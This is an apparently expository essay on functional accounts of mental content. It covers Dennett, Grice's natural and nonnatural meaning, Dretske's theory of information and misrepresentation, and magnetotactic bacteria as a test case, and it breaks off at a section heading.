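# Functional accounts of mental content: how internal states can be about distant things and not the signals that carry them

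## Mental content and the claim that brains must track distant causes

The content of a mental state is what the state is about, or what it presents as being so. The belief that London is crowded has the content that London is crowded, and it is mistaken if London is half empty that day. The possibility of such mistakes is a large part of what a theory of content has to explain. Functional accounts try to explain it by looking at what a state does for the creature or machine that has it. Their difficulty is that a brain receives only what arrives at its own nerve endings, yet its states seem to be about distant things such as cities and predators.

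Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something and has no special connection with intending to act. In their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality* (1987), Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland explain why aboutness is an odd relation. If I sit next to Jones, then Jones must exist, and if Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I am sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone thinks. Beliefs and desires, however, can be about things that do not exist, as beliefs about phlogiston were. A woman may also hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping (in one clear sense, at least) that the Mad Strangler will. And a belief about a frog could not become a belief about a house and remain the same belief, whereas a chair stays the same chair whoever sits in it.

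Dennett and Haugeland argue that a belief about Poseidon is not about the believer's idea of Poseidon, even though Poseidon does not exist. A person who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea can't be what she wants. When the object does exist, the belief is about the object itself, so a belief about London is about the city and not an idea of it. A theory of content therefore has to account for the distance between an internal state and its object. Franz Brentano, who revived the term "intentionality" for this property of being about something in the nineteenth century, thought that no physical phenomenon could have it, and the functional accounts are attempts to show how one could.

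### From the leopard to the tree

Suppose a leopard is crouching in the grass thirty metres from a monkey. Sunlight reflects off the leopard's coat, and some of it enters the monkey's eye, where the lens projects a pattern onto the retina. Receptor cells turn the pattern into electrical signals, which travel along the optic nerve to the brain and produce a state there. That state activates the monkey's muscles, and the monkey runs up a tree.

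The leopard is the distal cause of the brain state, the thing further out in the world that produced the signal. The pattern on the retina is the proximal cause, the signal that reaches the system's inputs. The brain state is an internal mediating response because it lies between the inputs and the behaviour. "Distal" refers to a position in the causal chain, not to physical distance.

The same leopard produces different retinal patterns at noon and at dusk, or from the side and head-on, and these patterns need not have much in common. A well-made stuffed leopard could also produce the same pattern as a live one. Only the live leopard threatens a monkey, though. A monkey whose brain sorted retinal patterns by their resemblance to one another would not survive long, because it would group a leopard at noon with an antelope at noon.

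A single episode, in which one pattern of light is followed by one dash for a tree, fits too many descriptions to show what the monkey's state is about. Jonathan Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, insists that students of animal minds must look at classes of sensory inputs because one-off cases are uninterpretable. If the monkey runs from leopards at noon, at dusk and when they are half hidden, those occasions have a leopard in common but not a pattern of light, which is a reason to include the leopard in the explanation.

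A list of what causes the monkey's internal state does not yet give a reason to call any of the monkey's responses a mistake. If the monkey also runs from stuffed leopards, one could say that stuffed leopards belong to the class of things the state represents. A state misrepresents when its content does not match how things are. A list of its causes, however long, contains no mismatches, so the standard for a mistake has to come from something else.

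### Selected function

Many philosophers look for the standard in biology. A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping sound that physicians find very useful. But only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts moved blood survived and had offspring, and the thump was a by-product. Pumping is the heart's selected function, meaning the effect that explains why selection favoured the trait. Evolution, learning or a designer can do the selecting.

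A thing keeps its selected function even when it fails to perform it. A heart in fibrillation does not pump, but it is still an organ for pumping, which is why we say it is failing. Selected function provides the sort of standard needed in the stuffed leopard case. If evolution kept the monkey's brain mechanism because it got monkeys away from leopards, then running from a stuffed one is a failure by that standard, even though every nerve cell has behaved according to physical laws.

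Theories that derive content from selected function are called teleosemantics. David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. For Papineau, these responses determine what the calls represent. The leopard call's function is to prompt behaviour that suits the presence of a leopard, so the call is true if a leopard is nearby and false otherwise. Its content therefore comes at least as much from what the call leads to as from what triggers it.

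In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy* (posted online in 2010), Dennett also bases all attributions of content on function, meaning the roles that inner items play in "the biological economy of the organism", or in the engineering economy of a robot. He uses "function" as an engineer would, for what a part is for, and explicitly sets aside the sense in which a function is just a causal role.

### Dennett's claim, clause by clause

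Dennett gave his fullest short statement of the brain's task in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981). He says the brain should produce internal mediating responses that change with the significance of their distant causes, but stay steady when their immediate causes change in ways that don't affect that significance. It should also react to these responses in ways that tend to improve the creature's prospects, provided the responses are varying as they should.

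The "significance" of a distal cause is what it means for the creature, and the response has to vary with that, not just with the presence of an object. A monkey that responded identically to live and dead leopards would waste time hiding in trees. Dennett counts both of Paul Grice's kinds of meaning as significance. Natural meaning is roughly the meaning of a symptom, and nonnatural meaning is roughly the meaning of a message.

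The second clause concerns "irrelevant" variation, which the creature should ignore because it has no bearing on the significance of the cause. The size of the physical change doesn't indicate which variation is irrelevant. A cloud crossing the sun changes the light at nearly every point on the retina but doesn't matter to the monkey, while two small bright spots appearing in the grass affect hardly any of the retina but should make the monkey flee.

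This clause could state what it takes to have content at all, or only what it takes to do the job well. Some philosophers defend the stronger reading, holding that a state counts as a representation, and not as one more link in a causal chain, only if it is decoupled from specific stimulus conditions. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, argues that this demand does not fit sensory ecology, the study of how animals use their senses in their surroundings. Ganson holds that even a sensory state with the fixed job of tying one output to one input can carry information that the animal needs in order to succeed. An experimenter could reveal this by interfering with the information alone and leaving the state's causal role as it was. If Ganson is right, a very rigid creature may have states with content, although they will go wrong when the light changes. Dennett's clause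 reads more naturally in the weaker way, as a description of the function of brains, which some brains perform much better than others.

The third clause is about use. Without it, the first two would also describe an excellent measuring instrument that nobody reads. In his retrospective, Dennett recalls his 1978 thought experiment in which someone locked in the control room of a giant robot has to make sense of the incoming signals. He concluded that translating the signals into the right inner code achieves nothing unless it also puts the information in a position to govern what the robot does. He had already made a related point in his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Information is *for* a system, rather than for its users or builders, only if the system has some use for it, and so only if it has needs.

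The proviso at the end of the clause separates errors in the mediating response from errors in how the brain uses it. Suppose the monkey climbs a tree when it sees the stuffed leopard. The mediating response has varied wrongly, but the monkey's brain has used it correctly, since climbing is what a monkey should do if there is a leopard. A monkey that registered a real leopard but walked towards it would have a correct mediating response and use it wrongly.

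One might object that "as they ought to" assumes what an account of error was supposed to explain. The reply has to be that the "ought" comes from selected function, so the response should vary with whatever it had to vary with for selection to favour the mechanism. Even those who accept this reply disagree about how much it establishes. Papineau's formula gives each call a definite truth condition. Dennett thinks that attributions of function are interpretations that rely on assumptions about good design, and that when two interpretations fit a creature's whole history equally well, no further fact decides between them. He adds that such ties are vanishingly unlikely in practice. His example is Tom, who says that he has an older brother in Cleveland and also that he is an only child. Dennett sees no reason to suppose that there must be an answer to what Tom really believes.

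### Where the idea came from, and what it is about

The idea in the 1981 sentence goes back to Dennett's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain* (1965), which has a chapter called "Content and Function". The preface describes the thesis's discussion of the content of neural states as in effect "a physicalistic theory of intentionality". The corresponding section of *Content and Consciousness* (1969) is titled "Function and Content". Dennett has called that section the first published expression of the idea and the foundation of everything he did afterwards.

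In his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), Dennett describes how he arrived at the idea. A graduate discussion group in Oxford was debating what one should say about trying to raise an arm that has gone to sleep. Dennett suggested that it might help to find out what happens in the brain, and the others stared at him in disbelief. He then asked a medical student what brains were made of. Neurons, with their many inputs and modifiable outputs, seemed to him ideal for building networks that could learn by a sort of evolution. Such networks would remove the need for an inner clerk who reads the brain's messages and files them by content. A theory that relies on such a clerk must still explain how the clerk understands the messages.

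The same 1969 book distinguishes two levels of explanation, which helps to limit the claim's scope. Personal-level explanations deal with people and their sensations, beliefs and actions, while sub-personal explanations deal with brains and events in the nervous system. Dennett's sentence about mediating responses belongs to the sub-personal level. Jennifer Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, defends the early distinction and thinks that Dennett later abandoned it. On her reading, when we explain something at the personal level by citing someone's reasons, we cannot explain it again by citing the states of that person's brain; an explanation that cites the brain is no longer about the person. If Hornsby is right, a complete account of the monkey's mediating responses, or ours, would still not be an account of what anyone believes.

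It is also puzzling how the claim fits with Dennett's best-known doctrine, the intentional stance. To take this stance towards a thing is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it rationally should have. Stephen Stich stresses in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011) that such a description makes no commitment about inner workings. He cites two imaginary robots that both act just as a woman called Mary acts. One has internal processes that closely model Mary's and the other runs on a quite different program, but the intentional stance does not distinguish between them. It is therefore unclear why Dennett should care about internal mediating responses. The title of the 1981 essay suggests the answer, which is that the two ideas belong to different kinds of psychology. The intentional stance belongs to a kind that treats the creature as a black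 box, while the claim about mediating responses belongs to a kind that looks inside the creature to explain how mere tissue could produce behaviour that the stance can predict.

### Syntactic and semantic engines

A brain is a physical mechanism, so what it does next depends only on the signals now reaching it and its own present condition. Dennett reports that his early speculations about brain mechanisms always led him to conclude that a brain would do what "current, local, mechanical circumstances" caused it to do, whatever its states might mean from a God's-eye view.

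Dennett calls a mechanism of this sort a syntactic engine. It responds only to the physical form of its inputs, such as their strength, timing and arrangement. A semantic engine would respond to what its inputs mean. Suppose the live leopard and the perfect dummy produce exactly the same light at the monkey's eye. A semantic engine would still treat them differently, because only the leopard means danger. But if the monkey's brain is in the same condition on both occasions, it will respond in the same way, because neither the brain nor its inputs differ. The same argument applies to any mechanism, and in *Intuition Pumps* (2013) Dennett says that a true semantic engine is physically impossible.

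Brains can nevertheless come close. Dummy leopards are rare, and where monkeys evolved, certain patterns of light nearly always came from leopards. A mechanism that responds to those patterns will therefore nearly always behave as a semantic engine would. Natural selection can produce such mechanisms because the animals that have them survive more often.

Dennett's example in the 1981 essay is eating. An animal needs to stop when it has eaten enough food, but it has only a crude switch that trips when friction in the throat is followed by stretching of the stomach, both of which a mechanism can detect. In the animal's normal surroundings, food causes this sequence, so the switch usually trips at the right time. It would also trip if someone fed the animal wet sawdust, and the animal would then stop eating without having had any nourishment. The example is useful partly because everything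 in it happens within a few inches, yet the throat and stomach signals are still only evidence of the condition that matters, which is having eaten. They differ from that condition in the same way that the light differs from the leopard.

Guy Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennett's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, notes that Dennett's essay describes this way of building a mind as assembling "a bag of tricks" and hoping that nature will be kind. Hoffman, who was interested in building artificial collaborators, also complains that the essay gives no guidance on how to find the tricks. The complaint is fair, because Dennett's claim covers only what a brain has to achieve and why it can achieve it only approximately. Finding out which tricks a particular brain uses takes experiments.

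If the form of internal states is enough to cause behaviour, why mention their meaning? One could in principle trace the monkey's dash for the tree from receptor to muscle without using the word "leopard". Bennett's good answer, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, is that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals groups together behaviour that a chemical account would leave unrelated. The noon escape and the dusk escape involve different light, different receptors and different leg movements, but both are escapes from a leopard, and somebody with only the chemistry would miss that. Dennett calls content a "heuristic overlay" on the physical story, though he holds that the pattern it picks out is real.

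### A gloss in bits

Information theory can make the first two clauses of Dennett's claim more exact, but this interpretation is not his, and the claim itself contains no mathematics.

Let D be the distal state, P the proximal signal and M the mediating response, with D → P → M, so that the distal state affects the response only through the signal. The mutual information I(M;D) is the amount, in bits, by which learning the response reduces uncertainty about the distal state. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The conditional mutual information I(M;P|D) is the information the response carries about the signal once the distal state is known. The first clause requires a high I(M;D), and the second requires a low I(M;P|D).

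For a chain of this form, the two quantities add up to I(M;P), the total information the response carries about the signal. Part of that information is about the state of the world, and the rest is about differences in the signal that the state of the world does not determine. The chain also implies that I(M;D) can never exceed I(P;D), so no processing in the brain can recover information about the leopard that the light did not carry. This is another form of the limit on syntactic engines.

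Suppose a predator is present half the time. When it is present, the retina receives pattern a or b, equally often. When it is absent, the retina receives c or d, equally often. Here are four ways a brain might respond.

| Response | Bits about the predator | Bits about irrelevant differences |
|---|---|---|
| On for a or b, off otherwise | 1 | 0 |
| On for a, off otherwise | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| On for a or c, off otherwise | 0 | 1 |
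| A different state for each pattern | 1 | 1 |

The response to a-or-b is ideal because it is on exactly when there is a predator, whichever of the two patterns occurs. The response to a alone is on a quarter of the time, so an observer who knows only this has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it is on. Knowing whether a predator is present reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, because the response is always off when there is no predator and equally likely to be on or off when there is one. The difference, about 0.31 bits, is the information the response carries about the predator. The remaining half bit concerns whether the pattern was a or b, which is of no use to the animal. The response in the last row copies the retina. It keeps all the information about the predator, but the brain must still sort the patterns that indicate a predator from those that don't.

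If a swaying bush produces a or b, with equal probability, on a fifth of the occasions when no predator is there, I(P;D) falls from 1 bit to about 0.61 bits. No response to this signal can carry more information than that about P.

The gloss omits much of Dennett's claim. It ignores how much harm each kind of error does. With the bush included, the response to a-or-b carries 0.61 bits and never misses a predator. An animal with different eyes might have a response that gives no false alarms but misses one predator in ten, and this would carry about 0.76 bits. If a false alarm only interrupts feeding for a few seconds but a miss is fatal, the first animal is better off, even though its response carries less information. The measure is also the same for a response and its reverse. A state that comes on only for c or d carries exactly as much information about the predator as one that comes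 on for a or b. Only how the animal uses the state, by running or by continuing to feed, could make it an alarm or an all-clear.

A deeper limitation is that someone has to choose D. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), a paper on what it takes for simulated creatures to have goals, points out that measuring the correlation between inner and outer states requires an independent observer to first select and categorise the relevant features of the environment. In the example above, the chosen variable was "predator or no predator". The ideal response carries one bit about that variable, but it also carries one bit about the variable "a-or-b or c-or-d", which is a fact about the retina. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to say that the response is about the predator rather than the light.

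## Grice's two kinds of meaning: measles spots and bus bells

Dennett took the two kinds of meaning in his formula from the philosopher Paul Grice's article *Meaning* (1957). Grice starts from ordinary remarks that contain the verb "mean". A doctor might say of a patient, "Those spots mean measles." A passenger who hears a bus conductor signal to the driver might say, "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full." Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural, and he gives five tests for telling them apart.

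The most important test for a theory of content is whether what is meant has to be true. No one can say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. If the patient turns out to have an allergy instead, the doctor was wrong to say that the spots meant measles. But the three rings of the bell meant that the bus was full even if the conductor had miscounted and it wasn't. Grice's other example is the remark that Smith couldn't get on without his "trouble and strife", which is rhyming slang for "wife". The remark meant that Smith found his wife indispensable, even if he had deserted her seven years earlier. "x means that p" entails p when the meaning is natural but not when it is nonnatural, so what is meant nonnaturally can be false.

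The remaining tests concern ways of continuing or rephrasing the two remarks. Someone who accepts the remark about the bell can go on to talk about "what was meant by" the rings, and can conclude that somebody, namely the conductor, meant it by them (or at any rate should have). Neither step works for the spots, since nobody meant anything by them. One can also put what the rings mean in quotation marks, and say that they mean "the bus is full", but one can't do this with the spots. The remark about the spots keeps its sense when reworded as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles". Rewording the remark about the bell in the same way changes its sense. The fact that the bell rang three times may well mean that the bus is full, but someone who says this is treating the rings as evidence, as an inspector might who knows that this conductor never miscounts, so the same three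 rings can have both kinds of meaning.

Grice allows that some uses of "mean" may not fit neatly into either group. He prefers his labels to the older contrast between natural and conventional signs because some gestures have nonnatural meaning with no convention behind them, and a harsh budget can mean a hard year without being a sign of one.

### Showing and telling

Grice argues that the bell's nonnatural meaning can't be explained just by what causes conductors to ring it and what the rings cause drivers to think. Conductors tend to ring three times when they think the bus is full, and drivers who hear three rings tend to think so too. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson had explained meaning by roughly this kind of tendency, adding that the tendencies must come from conditioning that goes with the use of the sign in communication. Grice points out that a man who expects to spend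 the evening dancing will often dress in a tail coat, and that anyone who sees him dressing may well guess where he is going. But putting on a tail coat doesn't mean "I am going to a dance" in the way that the rings mean "the bus is full". Stevenson's extra condition would exclude the coat, but only by relying on the notion of communication, which the account was supposed to explain. The objection also matters for functional accounts of content, because they too begin from what causes a state and what it causes.

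Grice turns instead to what a particular person means on a particular occasion. He suggests that to mean something by an action, I must intend it to produce a belief in somebody and also intend that person to recognise my intention. The first intention is not enough on its own. Suppose I leave B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B did it. I intend to produce a belief, but I haven't told the detective anything, and my plan depends on his not noticing what I am up to.

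That is still too broad. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist on a dish, he wants her to believe that John is dead and doesn't mind her knowing that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's intentions, so he has openly let her know that John is dead without telling her.

Grice compares two cases to isolate the role of recognizing an intention. In the first, I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. In the second, I show him a drawing I made of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if I had left it in his room by accident, so his recognition of my intention makes little or no difference. But if he thinks I drew the picture as a doodle or a work of art, it gives him no reason to believe anything about his wife. The drawing can inform him only if he thinks I am trying to inform him.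 Grice concludes that I meant something nonnaturally by the drawing but not by the photograph.

On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. "Utterance" covers drawings, gestures and rings on a bell, and the effect need not be a belief. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, but one who stops it by standing in its path need not mean anything by doing so. Grice also requires that the recognition give the audience a reason for the response, and not merely cause it. Suppose a man blushes whenever he recognises that I am grunting to make him blush. My intention works through his recognition of it, but Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything, because the man can't help blushing, whereas a listener can refuse to believe what I say.

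On this view, the standing meaning of three rings comes from what people generally intend by them, which may differ from what one conductor meant by them this morning. Grice admits that this account sometimes fits awkwardly. A red traffic light means that traffic is to stop, but it would be odd to say that the city corporation meant this by the light's latest change.

Many critics have complained that the analysis requires too much of speakers. The conductor has to intend the driver to recognise that the conductor intends the driver to believe that the bus is full, which involves four nested attitudes. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, shows how hard it is to establish even simpler nested attitudes. Peter Ashley had written to him about a dog that wanted the chair Ashley was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair.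 She seems to have intended Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out, but she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door. Similarly, a conductor may only have learned that the driver skips the next stop after three rings.

Grice anticipated the complaint, and denied that he was filling our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Speakers seldom formulate a plan. We attribute intentions to them by the standards we use for other actions, including what people normally do and what would make sense in the circumstances; a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump. Dennett, in *Comment on Grabarczyk*, goes further and suggests that Grice presented a "free-floating rationale" as if it were explicit reasoning. A free-floating rationale is a reason why a practice works that nobody need have thought of. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution,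 Error and Intentionality*, gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo that tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other eggs are potential rivals for food and care, but the chick surely doesn't know that. Likewise, the bell works because drivers take the rings as meant for them and would ignore a ring they thought was accidental, even if nobody on the bus has thought this through.

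I find this a good defence of Grice's account of why telling works. It is a weaker defence of his idea that a speaker's intentions determine what the speaker means, because on Dennett's version those intentions may depend partly on how we interpret the speaker.

Neither reply helps explain how brain states get their content. Grice explains what the rings mean by appealing to the conductor's intentions and the driver's beliefs, which already have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* therefore classes his theory as one that doesn't try to explain how content arises from something without it. His analysis can't be applied inside the head either, because nobody sends the monkey's nerve signals intending the monkey to recognise an intention. Philosophers who wanted to explain content in physical terms turned to natural meaning, which existed before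 there were any speakers.

### Natural meaning as information

The American philosopher Fred Dretske turned natural meaning into a theory of information in a book of 1981. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its central definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the source, the thing the signal is about, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in my tank if, given the reading, the probability that the tank contains petrol is 1. The second condition ensures that the signal adds something to what the receiver knows, and what it adds depends on k. If I know that your knight has just moved and that your own pieces block all but two of the squares it could have reached,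 then learning that it isn't on one of those two gives me the information that it is on the other. Someone who hadn't been following the game would get less information from the same signal.

Dretske's definition concerns what one particular signal conveys, whereas the measure in bits that I used for the predator and the retina is an average over many occasions. He thinks averages are fine for engineers but can't give the content of a message, since there is no average of the news that my grandmother has had a stroke and the news that my daughter is getting married.

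The probability also has to reflect a lawful connection, not a coincidence. My thermometer reads 72°F, and both our rooms happen to be at that temperature. The thermometer carries information only about my room, because it would have read differently if my room had been colder, whatever the temperature in yours. For the same reason, if all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a brain state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. In this way, information is a little like the woman's hope about Jones, which was not a hope about the Mad Strangler.

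Dretske requires a probability of 1 for three reasons. First, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a berry is ripe and 0.91 probable that it is sweet, but only 0.82 probable that it is both. Second, information could be lost along a chain. Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy preserves the text. With links of 0.91, the probability can drop to about 0.83 after two steps. The third reason comes from the theory of knowledge. If a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know merely from this that the ball somebody has drawn is red. So, Dretske argues, you don't have the information that it is.

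The copying principle lets information pass along a chain of signals, so a single signal can carry information about several links in the chain. If the sound at my ear carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske accepts that a signal has no single informational content. This is awkward for a theory of content, because we want the monkey's state to be about the leopard and not about each link between the leopard and the brain.

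### When smoke makes fire likelier

Hardly anything in an animal's surroundings guarantees anything else, and Dretske acknowledges the worry that almost no signal carries information on his definition. Later theorists have often used a weaker notion, on which a signal carries information about a condition if it raises the probability of that condition.

Take a forest in which there is a fire on 1% of days. Smoke is visible on 90% of the days with a fire and on 2% of the others, when it drifts over from the chimneys of a village. Out of 10,000 days, 100 have a fire, and 90 of these have smoke. Of the 9,900 days without a fire, 198 have smoke. So there are 288 smoky days, 90 of which have a fire:

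P(fire | smoke) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31.

Smoke raises the probability of fire from 1% to about 31%. On Dretske's definition, it doesn't carry the information that there is a fire, even on the 90 smoky days when there is one. On the weaker notion, it carries information about fire on all 288 smoky days, and a deer would benefit from fleeing whenever it sees smoke, provided that running takes little effort and a fire would kill it. A clear sky also carries information about fire on the weaker notion, because it lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

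The weaker notion is more useful to a biologist, but it gives up the features that Dretske wanted to protect. For example, one event can raise the probability of a second, and the second can raise the probability of a third, even though the first lowers the probability of the third. Suppose a die shows 1 or 2. The number is then certain to be 3 or less, and a number of 3 or less raises the probability of a 3 from one sixth to one third. But a roll of 1 or 2 rules out a 3.

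### The short-circuited doorbell

Dretske used a doorbell to show that natural meaning can't misrepresent. Normally a visitor presses the button, current flows and the bell rings. One day a short circuit makes the current flow without anyone pressing the button. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Dretske says that the ring then does not indicate that anyone is pressing the button, even though it normally does and was designed to. As Feser (2010) explains the example, the ring now naturally means only that there is current in the circuit, which is true. The ring therefore hasn't misrepresented anything, although a householder who opens the door expecting a visitor has made a mistake.

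The same move explains away every apparent error, including the monkey's alarm at a stuffed leopard, which naturally means only that something leopard-shaped is in view. Dretske accepts this about information, and says that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, and *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* asks how a sign could ever misrepresent if it carries information only when the probability is 1. One speaker in the online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complains that most interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal states of neural networks represent, fails to handle this standard difficulty.

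I don't think the weaker notion lets us call the smoke wrong either, even though it allows smoke to raise the probability of a fire when there isn't one. On the 198 chimney days, the smoke did make a fire more likely. It also made it more likely that people in the village had lit their stoves, and they had. To count the smoke as wrong on those days, we need a reason to take its content to be fire and not stoves, or fire-or-stoves, and the probabilities don't supply one.

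The ring lacks a standard that it can fail to meet. When we say that a doorbell is *supposed* to indicate a visitor, the standard comes from the people who installed it. For the monkey's brain, the standard would have to come from selected function.

Mental content fits neither of Grice's two kinds of meaning. The monkey's state can be mistaken, so it fails the entailment test for natural meaning. But nobody meant anything by it, so it doesn't satisfy his analysis of nonnatural meaning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual view that mental content is nonnatural but, unlike the meaning of a stop sign, doesn't derive from anyone's arrangements. This view uses Grice's term without his analysis. Vervet alarm calls seem to be in the same position. A leopard call can be false, at least on Papineau's account, and it may be false even if the caller has no intention about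 what other monkeys recognise.

### Smoke and the shout of "fire"

Dennett's formula includes both kinds of meaning because the same significance can reach a brain by either route. If you are in a theatre and smoke comes from under a door, the smoke is the distal cause of the pattern on your retina, and its natural meaning is that something is burning. If somebody shouts "Fire!", the shout is the distal cause of the vibration in your ear, and it has the same meaning nonnaturally. The light and the sound have nothing in common that a mechanism could use to group them. But both require the same response, and a person whose brain could handle only one of them would be in danger whenever the other was the only warning.

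The part of the formula about irrelevant variation applies to words as much as to leopards. In a theatre, a hoarse "Fire!" from the balcony sounds different from a shrill one from the stage, and a German tourist's "Feuer!" sounds more different still, but all three mean the same thing. Conversely, an officer's "Fire!" to a line of riflemen may sound just like the one in the theatre but mean something else. So a brain can't sort utterances by meaning just from how alike they sound, and a machine that received only sentences would have to sort them without other evidence, such as smoke.

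A shout also has natural meaning. Dretske gives the case of Herman, who says he won't come to a party. His statement means only that he won't come, but it may carry the information that he doesn't like the host, or that he speaks English. A shout of "Fire!" likewise carries information about the shouter, and about fires too, if people who shout are reliable. If the probability of a fire is still 1%, and somebody shouts in half of all fires and on one in a thousand of the other occasions, then a shout raises the probability of a fire to about 83%. That makes the shout much better evidence of fire than the smoke over the forest.

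If a prankster shouts "Fire!" every night, the shout becomes much weaker evidence of fire. Its nonnatural meaning doesn't change, and the prank depends on this, because a newcomer who hears the word will run for the exit. The regular audience understands the shout equally well but stays seated. Their brains have to register both what the shouter means and how strongly the shout indicates a fire. If smoke also comes under the door one night, they have good evidence of fire and should leave.

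## Bacteria that steer by magnetism

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske looked for a standard of correctness that, unlike a doorbell's, doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. One of his test cases was a bacterium with an internal magnet.

Magnetotactic bacteria make tiny crystals of magnetic iron minerals and usually arrange them in chains. *Escape motility of multicellular magnetotactic prokaryotes* credits Bellini with discovering the bacteria in 1963 and Blakemore with tracing their behaviour to the crystals in 1975. Blakemore thought of the bacteria as swimming compass needles. The comparison is apt because the magnetic field turns the whole cell, even if it is dead. A living cell also rotates its flagella, filaments that push it through the water along the field line.

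In the Northern Hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards as it points north, and the slope gets steeper with latitude. A bacterium that swims north in a northern pond therefore moves down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen, and away from surface water with enough oxygen to harm it. In the Southern Hemisphere it would have to swim south to go down. Blakemore, Frankel and Kalmijn (1980) found several kinds of bacteria in southern sediments that did so. They also reported that a strong magnetic pulse of one or two millionths of a second permanently reverses a cell's magnet, and the cell then swims the other way. Frankel, Blakemore and colleagues (1981), in *Magnetotactic Bacteria at the Geomagnetic Equator*, described samples from Fortaleza in Brazil, where the field is nearly level and neither direction leads down. North-seeking and south-seeking bacteria were about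 equally common there.

A bar magnet can overpower the earth's magnetic field and lead a bacterium up towards the surface. Moving the bacterium to the other hemisphere would have the same effect. Dretske imagines a southern bacterium transplanted to the North Atlantic, where it swims up into water that kills it.

Dretske introduced the notion of functional meaning to count this as an error. A state functionally means whatever it has the function of naturally meaning, even when it fails to do so. Feser explains that Dretske thought an organism's states most plausibly get their functions from its biological needs. The bacterium needs oxygen-poor water, and in its home waters the direction of its magnet naturally means that such water lies that way. So perhaps the magnet's function is to indicate where oxygen-poor water is, and it misrepresents this when a bar magnet is nearby.

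### What later experiments found

Laboratory work has confirmed that swimming in the wrong magnetic direction harms bacteria. In *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026) grew one species in tubes with oxygen at the top, using coils to imitate the magnetic field of one hemisphere or the other. After about ten generations, most cells in each tube swam in the direction that suited their field. They then put the cells in thin glass capillaries open to the air at one end. Cells of this species gather in a band a few millimetres below the surface, where the oxygen concentration is 2 to 4 micromolar, compared with 216 at the surface. When the field in the capillary pointed the wrong way for the cells, the peak of the band was 70 to 75% weaker.

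However, mutants with no magnets formed good bands in either field, about as well as magnetic cells in the right field and clearly better than magnetic cells in the wrong one. In a capillary, then, a magnet helps little, and it is a serious handicap if it steers the cell the wrong way. Magnets may be more useful in the narrow gaps between grains of sediment. Petroff, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetotactic bacteria optimally navigate natural pore networks*, sent bacteria through artificial pores. The bacteria made the fastest progress when they swam about the width of one pore in the time they took to line up with the field.

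Mao, Egli and colleagues (2022) kept mud from a Bavarian lake in an aquarium and cancelled the earth's magnetic field for six months (*Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria*). One rod-shaped species fell from about 13 cells per microlitre to 6, while the round cells in the same mud showed no clear change. In a second experiment they reversed a vertical field every 24 hours, so that it led the cells the wrong way every other day. The round cells had survived without a field, but under this one they fell from about 14 per microlitre to 0.5.

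*South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere* (Simmons, Bazylinski and Edwards, 2006) describes a species that fits the standard story less well. In the usual test, more than 90% of these bacteria, found in Salt Pond in Falmouth, Massachusetts, swam south. Swimming south should have taken them up into the oxygen, but they lived at the same depths as north-seeking bacteria of other species. Simmons and colleagues suspect that the test is misleading. The bacteria are tested in a drop of water exposed to air, where they meet far more oxygen than usual, and they may behave differently in the pond.

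Real magnetotactic bacteria also respond to more than magnetism. According to *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, which way a cell swims along the field line depends on how its flagella rotate, which depends mainly on chemical conditions such as oxygen concentration, and to some extent on light and physical contact. The species that Weigel and Pfeiffer studied swims in the opposite direction when there is no oxygen. The philosophers' bacterium, which always swims the way its magnet points, is a simplification, but it is useful because it leaves so little for a theory of content to use.

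### Three candidates for the content

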